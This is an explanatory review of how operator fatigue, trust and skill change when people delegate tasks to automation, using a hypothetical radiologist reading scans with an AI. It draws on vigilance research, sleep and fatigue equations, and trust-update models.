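# Fatigue, Trust and Skill in People Who Delegate to Automation: How They Are Modelled and How Skill Is Lost

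## Why the operator has to be modelled as changing

In the study of automation, delegation means handing all or part of a task to an automated system. The operator is the person who works with the system, supervises it or takes over from it. Pilots delegate to autopilots, plant controllers to process computers, and doctors and programmers to AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility. Mathematical models mostly use a narrower notion, the delegation level, which is the share of tasks the operator hands over. An operator who hands over six tasks in ten has a delegation level of 0.6.

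Those who approve an automated system usually count on the operator to catch its mistakes. The European Union has written that expectation into its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of 27 July 2026), people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according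 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

An inspector can check an operator's competence and training on the day a hospital switches a system on, but cannot as easily check whether the operator will be alert at four in the afternoon or still able to do the work in three years. The list in Article 14 mentions neither fatigue nor loss of skill. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement like effective human oversight.

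Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight needs. They write about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally ask the user's permission. Users who face one such request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. This position paper draws on studies of quite different tasks, so it gives reasons to take the problem seriously but does not measure its size. Tomašev and colleagues treat the problem as a matter of staffing and ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The answer cannot be a fixed number if the expert's condition changes with the work.

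Suppose a radiologist, here called the reader, checks 100 scans a day for signs of disease. An AI can also read the scans. For each scan, the reader can work alone or pass it to the AI and then accept, check or overrule the AI's answer. The hospital approved this arrangement after a short trial in which rested, experienced readers caught most of the AI's mistakes. The trial measured how those readers performed during those weeks, but not how they would perform after two years of passing 60 of every 100 scans to the AI.

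### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

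Taking over from automation requires physical skills that deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A former expert who has spent years watching the automation may therefore perform like a novice when they take the controls. Operators also mostly have to step in when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that the person taking over then needs more skill and a lighter load than usual. An operator who is out of practice has less skill, and has the extra work of fixing their own poor corrections.

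Knowledge also depends on practice. People retrieve most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Without that practice, they retain little from classroom teaching. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do this.

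Monitoring the automation is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. And if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge its decisions. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

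The paper reports no new experiment, and some parts of its argument apply to the image reader better than others. Reading a scan doesn't involve controlling a valve, but recognising a rare tumour does depend on having seen many scans and later learned which patients were ill. If the AI takes the plain cases, the reader keeps the ambiguous ones and sees fewer ordinary scans to compare them with. A reader who handed over the hard cases and kept the easy ones would instead lose practice on hard cases, so how the argument applies depends on what people delegate. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

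### State variables, update rules and observations

Bainbridge described these changes in words. To work out how fast they happen, or which way of sharing the work would slow them, researchers need a way to use an operator's history to predict how they will change, and control engineering has a standard method for this.

A state variable is a quantity that sums up what matters about the past. The MIT lecture notes *6.241 Dynamic Systems and Control* (Frazzoli, 2011) define the state of a system as the information that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict what the system will do. One of their examples is a running total. You can work out tomorrow's total from today's total and tomorrow's addition, without a list of the earlier additions. For the image reader, a modeller would replace the record of every scan from the past ten years with a few numbers, such as levels of fatigue,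 trust and skill.

An update rule calculates the next value of a state variable from its present value and what has just happened. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025), a simulation of people who pick warehouse orders alongside a collaborative robot, uses about the simplest rules possible. At each step, fatigue changes by an amount that depends on what the worker and the robot did. High effort adds more fatigue than normal effort, walking adds more when the robot helps little, and a lot of help from the robot reduces fatigue slightly. Trust rises when the robot's action saves the worker effort, and falls when the robot errs or their actions conflict. These rules are assumptions about warehouse workers rather than findings, but they show what an update rule looks like.

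An observation is what somebody can measure. Trust and skill are hidden. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) stress that any test or questionnaire gives only a noisy reading of part of the operator's state, under particular conditions. A score on 50 test scans reflects the skill of the person reading them, but also how hard the scans were and how well that person had slept.

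*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) combines these elements in a model of 16 people in a driving simulator. Its state variables are trust, perceived risk and mental workload. At each time step, the new level of trust is a fraction of the old level, plus a term for the difficulty of the road (a construction zone or none), plus a constant. The rules for risk and workload have the same form. The observations are the drivers' own ratings, from 0 to 100, given while the simulator paused at intersections. Use of the automation is a separate, on-or-off variable. Each driver has a personal threshold for each state variable, and uses the automation when trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. Trust, perceived risk or both explained the switching for most drivers, and workload influenced it for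 only one driver.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted each driver's model to a drive and then judged it on that same drive, so their results show that the model can describe such behaviour for several of the drivers, but not how well it would forecast a new trip. To keep the model small, they also assumed that trust, risk and workload evolve in the same way whether the automation is on or off. That is reasonable for a short drive, but it leaves out the effect of delegating on the person, which worried Bainbridge.

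### Fatigue, trust and skill

Fatigue is a temporary fall in performance that builds up with work or monotony and goes away with rest. The definition includes monotony because having almost nothing to do can tire an operator just as surely as having too much to do.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. This wording is close to that of Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*.

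Skill is how well the operator performs the task without the system. Someone who reads scans with a steadily improving AI could sign better reports every year while getting worse at reading them without it.

| State variable | Rough time scale | What moves it in the image reader | What the hospital can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hours | Long lists and dull stretches; breaks and sleep | Slower or more erratic reading late in a shift |
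| Trust | Tens of interactions | Successes and mistakes of the AI that the reader notices | The reader's own ratings of the AI |
| Skill | Weeks to years | Scans read alone, with feedback; long spells without them | Accuracy with the AI switched off |

These time scales are order-of-magnitude estimates and will vary between people and tasks, but they matter a good deal for test design. A one-afternoon trial can detect fatigue and perhaps some change in trust, but skill will hardly have changed in that time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore record, for every effect, how long after the interaction it was measured. Modellers also make use of the difference between fast and slow changes. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, for example, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) hold skill and the delegation level fixed within a short window of many tasks and let them change only between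 windows.

Reliance refers to how the operator uses the system's output, by accepting, checking or overriding it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because an operator's actions also depend on other things, such as workload, the time available and confidence in their own ability. A reader with forty scans left at the end of the day may accept the AI's answers without trusting it much. A colleague may trust it completely and still read every scan because the department requires it. A log of accepted answers therefore records reliance, and a hospital that uses it to measure trust will sometimes be wrong.

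An operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match the system's true reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust can also be about right on average but wrong for particular kinds of cases. If the AI reads adults' scans well and children's badly, a reader who trusts it moderately on both will check the adults' scans too often and the children's too seldom.

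### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill the operator once had, because the system now does the work. Failure to acquire skill occurs when learners never gain it because the system did the practice tasks. Bainbridge considered both problems. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that those plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues extend this concern to AI agents, since someone who learns a task with an agent's help may never build the foundations they would need to step in.

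A hospital would need different evidence for a senior reader than for a trainee. It can compare the senior reader's unaided accuracy this year with their unaided accuracy five years ago. A trainee has no earlier level to fall from and may well be improving, but more slowly than they would have without the AI. The hospital can detect that shortfall only by comparing the trainee with others who learned in another way. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues similarly define an effect as the difference between the state a person reaches after one history of AI use and the state the same person would have reached after another, which need not be free of AI. Since nobody lives through both histories, a study has to compare groups.

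They also warn that worse work after the AI is turned off does not by itself prove that skill has been lost, since a useful tool is now missing. Dimming a reader's screen would also make them do worse, even if they read as skilfully as before.

Working with an AI can also change people in ways that are not simply a gain or loss of skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment with 86 medical students that Vicente and colleagues published in 2025. One group did a diagnostic task with a simulated AI that was right on most cases but consistently wrong on one class of difficult ones, while the other group had no AI. Then everyone worked alone. The students who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake, but they were slightly more accurate than the others on the kinds of case it had got right. Both results could have the same cause, because students who had adopted the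 AI's threshold for calling a case positive would do better on some cases and worse on others. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also do not rely on the published significance tests, which treated each student's many answers as independent. Even so, the pattern suggests that testing the image reader with one overall accuracy score could miss both changes, because the gain and the copied mistake could cancel out.

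### How the loop closes

Suppose the reader passes 60 of the day's 100 scans to the AI. With fewer scans to read in full, they may be less tired by the afternoon, unless they spend the time confirming one unremarkable answer after another. They trust the AI a little more after each answer that looks right. They also miss the practice of reading those 60 scans, and the effect on their skill may take months to show.

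Changes in fatigue, trust and skill affect the reader's choices the next day. A tired reader with a long list passes more cases to the AI, and so does a reader who has come to trust it. As unaided reading weakens, the AI looks better by comparison, which gives the reader a reason to delegate even more. Huang and Vishnoi build their model around how skill and delegation affect each other.

The chance of catching an error also changes. To catch one, the reader must look at the scan properly and then recognise that the AI's answer is wrong. Fatigue and trust mostly affect how the reader looks, while skill mostly affects whether they recognise the error. Suppose the AI gets 4 in every 100 delegated scans wrong. At the start, the reader looks at all of them properly and recognises three of the four errors, so one gets through. Two years later, the reader looks properly at a random half and recognises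 half of the errors there, so on average they catch one and three get through. The AI's accuracy hasn't changed since approval, but three times as many of its mistakes reach patients. These figures are made up, but a fall in unaided detection is a real possibility, given the observational evidence from colonoscopy that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite.

The loop can also run the other way. When the reader notices a mistake, they trust the system less, so they check more, read more scans themselves and regain some practice. But a wrong answer they accept seems like another success, so their trust keeps rising until somebody tells them what happened to the patient.

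## Fatigue: how it builds up, recovers and depends on what is delegated

Passing 60 of 100 scans to the AI may or may not leave the person reading scans less tired. That depends partly on how people cope with watching a system that rarely requires them to act, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War.

### The vigilance decrement

Norman Mackworth, whose vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited, began studying in 1943 why radar operators on British military aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job in the laboratory. Participants watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection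 over time on a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

An observer may detect fewer signals because their sensitivity (the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal) has declined, or because they have adopted a stricter criterion and want more evidence before they report anything. An image reader who loses sensitivity confuses healthy and diseased scans more often. A reader who adopts a stricter criterion also misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms. In the studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, stricter criteria and brief lapses of attention explain the decrement more consistently than lost sensitivity does. Some researchers therefore attribute much of the decrement to motivation and effort.

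Researchers often fit an exponential curve to the decrement. The curve describes a group's average fairly well, but few individuals follow it, so a hospital could not use it to decide when a particular reader should stop.

Researchers also disagree about whether the decrement matters outside the laboratory. Hancock, one of the critics whom Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, considers it largely a product of experiments that force people to watch something dull. In one mammography study, the readers' sensitivity did not fall with time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters more than missing a clock jump. But studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events as a drive goes on, and performance declines similarly in military surveillance.

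### Too much to do or too little

The dispute about the cause is older and still open. According to overload theories, monitoring is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. In support of these theories, experimenters have found that performance declines more steeply on more demanding tasks, and more steeply still in people who have slept too little. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when participants had to hold spatial information in memory.

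Underload theories start from the opposite observation, that monitoring is boring. Attention drifts to other thoughts because the task does not hold it. People have done worse on an undemanding monitoring task alone than with a second task added, and they report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on. Making the task more varied has improved performance. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that people find monitoring effortful, tiring and stressful, which early versions of the theory had trouble explaining because boredom alone would not obviously have these effects.

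Several accounts try to combine the two. In one, mental resources stay constant, but people gradually lose the ability to keep them on the task. In another, people weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing, mostly unconsciously. A third places underload and overload on one scale, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. Researchers who take this view distinguish active fatigue, which comes from doing too much, from passive fatigue, which comes from watching a system that needs little intervention. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate load. Later work did not always reproduce this result, so the middle of the scale is a plausible but not well-established target for designers.

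An image reader could have active fatigue after a morning of ambiguous scans and passive fatigue after an afternoon of confirming the AI's negative findings. The symptoms may look alike. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes drivers whose vigilance has declined as vulnerable to distraction and drowsiness, and likely to stop monitoring the automation and do something else. The two kinds of fatigue need different remedies, and a manager who sees a reader looking at a phone cannot tell whether to assign fewer scans or more interesting ones.

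### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep loss tires people whatever their work, and the tools that hospitals and airlines use to schedule shifts deal mainly with this kind of fatigue. These tools all derive from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982 and extended with Serge Daan and Domien Beersma in 1984. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, write that all current models for managing fatigue risk build on its principles to some extent.

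The first process is sleep pressure, H, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the constants from the 1984 paper and t in hours since the person woke up or fell asleep, the rules are:

Awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) × exp(−t / 18.2)

Asleep: H(t) = H₀ × exp(−t / 4.2)

H₀ is the pressure at the start of the period. Pressure rises a little more slowly with each hour awake and falls a little more slowly with each hour of sleep.

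The second process is the body clock, a wave with a period of about 24 hours. In the 1984 model, it raises and lowers the thresholds for falling asleep and waking up. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* estimates sleepiness at a given moment by subtracting the clock's contribution from sleep pressure: B = H − 0.1333x, where B is sleepiness, H is sleep pressure and x is the state of the clock.

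With these constants, if a reader sleeps from 11 pm to 7 am every night, H settles into a daily swing between about 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. At 4 pm, after nine hours awake, it is 0.45. If the same reader stays up for a night shift, H reaches 0.71 at 4 am. If the clock is a simple wave between −1 and 1, lowest at 4 am and highest at 4 pm, sleepiness is 0.31 in the afternoon and 0.85 at night. The clock widens the gap between the two times from 0.26 to 0.54 because it lowers sleepiness in the afternoon and raises it at night.

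Real data depart from the two-process model in ways that matter for rosters. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that the clock's drive for wakefulness peaks in the evening, later than the original papers assumed. In an experiment Dijk describes, people spent only six hours in bed for seven nights. Slow brain waves during sleep, the standard marker of sleep pressure, rose by only 6%, much as the model predicts, but daytime performance kept getting worse over the week. After several short nights, one night of recovery sleep can return the brain waves to normal, while some mental functions take days to recover. A roster that looks safe on sleep pressure alone could therefore leave readers increasingly fatigued over a run of early starts.

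Other models extend the same core. *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* includes a term for grogginess after waking. *Nurse rostering with fatigue modelling* builds a sleep model into nurses' shift planning and adopts a definition of fatigue as "the drive to sleep". Here, fatigue also includes the effects of work and monotony.

The narrower definition leaves out delegation, because neither equation has a term for what a person does while awake. Someone who has interpreted 100 difficult scans and a colleague who has spent the day watching the AI do the same get the same H if they slept the same hours.

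### Work and rest within a shift

Models from manufacturing do include the work people are doing. In 2013 Jaber, Givi and Neumann published a model that combines fatigue and recovery with learning and forgetting, and planners have since used it to divide work between people and robots. In factories, workers' fatigue and learning affect both output and quality. Combining these processes matters because workers get practice as they tire, and can forget some of what they learned while they rest.

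The fatigue part of such models is simple. *Application of accelerated life testing in human reliability analysis* (2022) gives one of the most popular versions:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Fatigue, F, is 0 in a fresh worker and approaches 1 as the hours of work, t, add up, at a speed set by the fatigue rate, λ. During rest, fatigue falls exponentially. After a break of τ hours, it equals its value at the start of the break multiplied by exp(−μτ), where μ is the recovery rate.

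Suppose the reader's fatigue rate is 0.1 per hour and the recovery rate is 1 per hour. After four hours of reading, fatigue is F = 1 − exp(−0.4) = 0.33. Half an hour's rest lowers it to 0.33 × exp(−0.5) = 0.20, and four more hours of reading raise it to 1 − (1 − 0.20) × exp(−0.4) = 0.46. Without the break, eight hours of reading would have raised it to 0.55.

These rates are invented, and measuring real ones takes several experiments in each working environment. F is an index of fatigue, not a rate of errors, so to predict missed tumours a modeller needs a second function that relates fatigue to mistakes. That function may differ between easy and hard scans.

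Fatigue may build up in a straight line rather than along an exponential curve. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) had people alternate between work and rest in a simulated construction workflow, sometimes with a robot, and repeatedly asked them how much effort they felt. Mental strain rose in a straight line during work. During rest it fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as the exponential rule implies. The difference between the two curves during work is modest after four hours, when a straight line with a slope of 0.1 per hour gives 0.40 and the exponential rule gives 0.33. After eight unbroken hours they give 0.80 and 0.55, and a planner would probably schedule the breaks differently. The study measured perceived strain rather than performance, and Wang and colleagues treat fatigue as a later result of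 such strain.

A break may also relieve only part of a person's fatigue. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* splits fatigue into a part that recovers with rest and a part that keeps growing through the session despite rest. Both parts make the person weigh effort more heavily against reward when deciding whether to accept the next piece of work. The image reader would therefore increasingly prefer to pass cases to the AI, even if they could still interpret them accurately.

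### Measurements from radiology

Alshabibi et al. (2020), cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), studied 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 healthy women would receive about 173 false alarms in the early morning and about 283 in the late morning.

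This is a large change within a few hours, and its direction is unexpected, because the kind of decrement that makes people stricter about reporting a signal would have led the readers to raise fewer false alarms. A comparison by time of day also cannot separate the effect of hours worked from the effects of the body clock or other differences between early and late sessions.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings from routine breast screening in Norway between 2012 and 2018, where radiologists read mammograms in batches. It compared readings by position in the batch, adjusting for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. True and false positives both became less common later in a batch. This fits a stricter criterion, since worse sensitivity alone would not normally reduce false alarms. Fatigue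 might not be the cause, though, because readers could also become stricter as they see one normal mammogram after another. Either way, the Norwegian readers and the workshop readers changed in opposite directions, which a model with a single fatigue curve for accuracy would miss.

Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues at University Hospital Basel studied written reports instead. According to Health Imaging's *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents’ reporting*, they compared 117,402 preliminary reports by residents, who are doctors in specialist training, with the versions corrected by senior staff. The two versions became less similar over the working day and the working week, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Edits are only an indirect sign of fatigue, because they include changes of wording as well as corrections of missed findings, and the senior staff were working through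 the same week. If tired seniors corrected less, the true decline in the drafts would be larger than the measured one.

Averages also hide large changes in individuals. Mou and colleagues examined records of people labelling simple photographs online and found nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. All nine had passed the attention checks. The researchers selected them because their accuracy had fallen, so these cases show that such drops happen in easy work but not how common they are.

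Demand for medical imaging has grown quickly. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* cites increases of 280% in CT and 380% in MRI examinations between 1996 and 2010. Several countries restrict doctors' working hours, but a review summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Mandating limits on workload, duty, and speed in radiology* (2022) found limited evidence for regulating radiologists' hours and called for more research before anyone imposed restrictions. Handing cases to an AI looks like an attractive alternative if it does relieve the radiologist.

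### Does a delegated task cost the operator nothing?

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, explicitly make the usual assumption that cases sent to the AI add nothing to the human expert's fatigue. Their system sends each case to either the AI or the expert, whose simulated accuracy first improves with warming up and then declines. Workload is a counter that goes up by one when the expert takes a case and stays the same when the AI does. Recovery happens only between sessions.

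This is a reasonable starting point for a case that the expert never sees, but much less so if the expert has to supervise the AI, as European law will require for high-risk systems. The expert is then at work for the whole session, and the effect on fatigue depends on how they spend the time that delegation frees.

The exponential model shows how much fatigue depends on this. Suppose again that reading has a fatigue rate of 0.1 per hour and that delegation frees 60% of the reader's time. If the reader spends the freed time supervising the AI, at a fatigue rate of m per hour, the combined rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × m. If the reader rests instead, fatigue falls during that time at the recovery rate used earlier. A reader who delegates nothing reaches a fatigue level of 0.33 after four hours.

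| How the reader spends the freed 60% of the time | Fatigue after four hours |
|---|---|
| Resting | 0.06 |
| In a way that has no effect on fatigue | 0.15 |
| Checking the AI, if that is half as tiring as reading | 0.24 |
| Reading extra scans | 0.33 |
| Watching the AI, if that is 1.5 times as tiring as reading | 0.41 |

Delegation raises fatigue whenever supervising is more tiring per hour than reading. The figures in the last row are hypothetical, but the case is realistic for automation that seldom needs the operator, such as a car that drives itself while the driver watches the road. Mou and colleagues cite a study of automated driving by Figalová and colleagues (2024) as evidence that researchers can measure the loss of alertness directly, from the brain's electrical activity. A radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan has more to do than such a driver, so the last row may not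 apply to radiologists.

Fatigue also depends on which cases the reader hands over. Suppose that 60 of the day's 100 scans are easy and take one unit of effort each, while the other 40 are hard and take three, for a total of 180 units. If the AI takes the easy scans, the number of cases falls by 60%, but the effort falls only by a third, to 120 units. The reader also loses the easy scans that gave them some relief between hard ones. If the AI takes the hard scans instead, the effort falls by two thirds, to 60 units, and the day becomes a long series of scans that are nearly all normal. The reader has less active fatigue but is more exposed to passive fatigue. Counting cases would make this seem the heavier workload, because 60 cases remain instead of 40, and would not measure the passive fatigue.

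A hospital could test whether supervising the AI tires its readers more or less than reading scans themselves. The same people would spend one session reading every scan and another of equal length supervising the AI, in random order and at the same time of day. After each session they would read a comparable set of test scans alone. If they did worse after supervising, the fatigue rate should be higher for a delegated case than for one they read themselves. The test would not detect readers who were alert but had stopped checking the AI because they trusted it, which needs a model of trust.

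## Trust: how it moves after each success and failure

Trust depends on what the operator has seen the system do, so a model of trust needs a rule for how much each success or failure changes it. John Lee and Neville Moray published such a rule in 1992, and researchers still test new models against it.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each one by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

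Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings, meaning a formula that calculates each value partly from earlier ones. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force, give its coefficients:

trust = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault

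Performance is a percentage of the best the plant can do. The fault code is 0 when there is no fault, and otherwise runs from 1, when the pump is off by 15%, to 4, when it is off by 35%. If performance stays at 80 and there are no faults, trust settles at 9.1. One fault of the largest size cuts it to 6.2, and over the next two trials it recovers to 8.6 and then 8.8. In practice a fault also lowers performance, which makes the drop in trust larger. Lee and Moray looked back only one trial because adding earlier ones did not improve the fit.

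The formula has no built-in ceiling. With performance at 100 and no faults, trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

### Carry-over, asymmetry and settling

Later models include three patterns found in such experiments. Trust at one moment depends partly on trust the moment before, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with the same system.

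Yang and colleagues tested the asymmetry with a system that failed often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people answered, received advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, answered again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

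The change in trust also depended on the person's own result. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept that answer. An image reader who behaved like this would lose less trust in an AI after a mistake they caught than after one they followed, although the AI was equally wrong in both cases.

Someone whose trust was a running average of the aid's results, with successes and failures weighted equally, would also lose more trust after a failure than they gained after a success. After eight successes in ten tasks, the average is 0.80. Another success raises it by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 0.07, because failures have been rarer. The asymmetry alone therefore does not show that people overreact to failures. The final ratings are better evidence that people give failures extra weight. After 40 rounds, average trust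 was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Each rating is below the aid's reliability, although a scale that ends at "I trust it completely" does not have to match a percentage of correct answers.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the three regularities into a compact model. It gives each person two counters, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. A success adds a fixed amount, the success gain s, to α. A failure adds the failure gain f to β. The counters define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each trust level between 0 and 1 is, and the model uses the mean of that distribution as its prediction:

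predicted trust = α / (α + β)

The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent the person's attitude before the task. A person with a large α₀ and a small β₀ starts out trusting. If both are large, it takes a lot of experience to change the person's level of trust.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a success gain of 20 and a failure gain of 50. Suppose both counters start at 50, so trust is 0.50. One success raises it to 70/120 = 0.58, while one failure lowers it to 50/150 = 0.33. After 100 tasks with a system that is right 90% of the time, the counters are at 1,850 and 550, and trust is 0.77. Another failure now lowers trust by less than 0.02, because each new outcome is small relative to the accumulated total.

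If the system's reliability, r, never changes, trust approaches a fixed level:

long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With the same gains and 90% reliability, that level is 18/(18 + 5) = 0.78. Even after long use, the person trusts the system less than its reliability warrants. For an imperfect system, long-run trust equals reliability only if the two gains are equal. The model also adapts slowly if the system changes, because old successes keep their full weight in the counters. If a software update made the image reader's AI worse, thousands of earlier good readings would keep predicted trust high for a long time. Guo and Yang list constant reliability among their assumptions.

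To fit the model to a new person, Guo and Yang need values for α₀, β₀, s and f. They first find the values that best explain the ratings of each earlier participant. The spread of those values gives a prior, a statement of which values are common before anyone has seen the new person's data. They then choose the values that maximise

Σ log Beta(tᵢ; αᵢ, βᵢ) + log P(α₀, β₀, s, f)

The sum runs over the new person's trust ratings, tᵢ, and favours values that make those ratings likely. The last term, the prior, favours values that were common among earlier participants. This is maximum a posteriori estimation. With only a few ratings, the prior largely determines the estimate, and each further rating gives the person's own data more weight.

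Guo and Yang tested the method on existing data from 39 people. Each had supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials, steering with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' own threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For each person, Guo and Yang built the prior from the other 38, fitted the model to ratings from the first ten trials, and then updated it with one rating in every ten. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a 2015 model that infers trust as a hidden quantity. They had to remove some inputs from the other two models, such as how often people intervened, so the comparison shows which model best predicts trust from the system's record alone.

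### If the operator misses some of the failures

Guo and Yang assume that people learn at once whether the system succeeded, but an image reader often does not. Their formula extends easily to this case if unnoticed failures count as successes. The calculation that follows is not in their paper, and nobody has tested it on people.

Let d be the share of failures that the operator notices. Noticed failures then make up a share q = (1 − r) × d of all tasks, and the operator counts everything else as a success:

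long-run trust = (1 − q) × s / ((1 − q) × s + q × f)

| Share of failures noticed | Long-run trust in a system that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| Three quarters | 0.83 |
| Half | 0.88 |
| 43% | 0.90 |
| A quarter | 0.94 |
| None | 1.00 |

Trust exceeds the system's true reliability when the operator notices fewer than about 43% of its failures. Above that share, trust is lower than true reliability, because a noticed failure counts for more than a success and this more than offsets the failures the operator misses.

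The reader described earlier worked with an AI that got 4 in every 100 delegated scans wrong, and at first caught three of the four errors. With these gains, the reader's trust would settle at 0.93, a little below the AI's true accuracy of 0.96. Two years later, the reader caught only one of the four, so trust would settle at 0.98 and the reader would overtrust the AI, even though the AI had not changed.

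### Do people fall into types?

Guo and Yang's model predicted trust much better for some people than for others. They used an algorithm that groups similar cases to sort the 39 participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" changed much as the model predicted. "Oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. One of the two features used for grouping was the model's own prediction error, so Bayesian decision makers were partly defined as people whose trust the model predicted well.

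Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, repeated the exercise with 130 people and a less reliable threat detector (right 62% to 70% of the time). They again found three groups: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Bhat and colleagues had found the same types in 2022 with a system that was right 85% of the time. X. Jessie Yang is an author of all three studies, so this is replication within one research programme.

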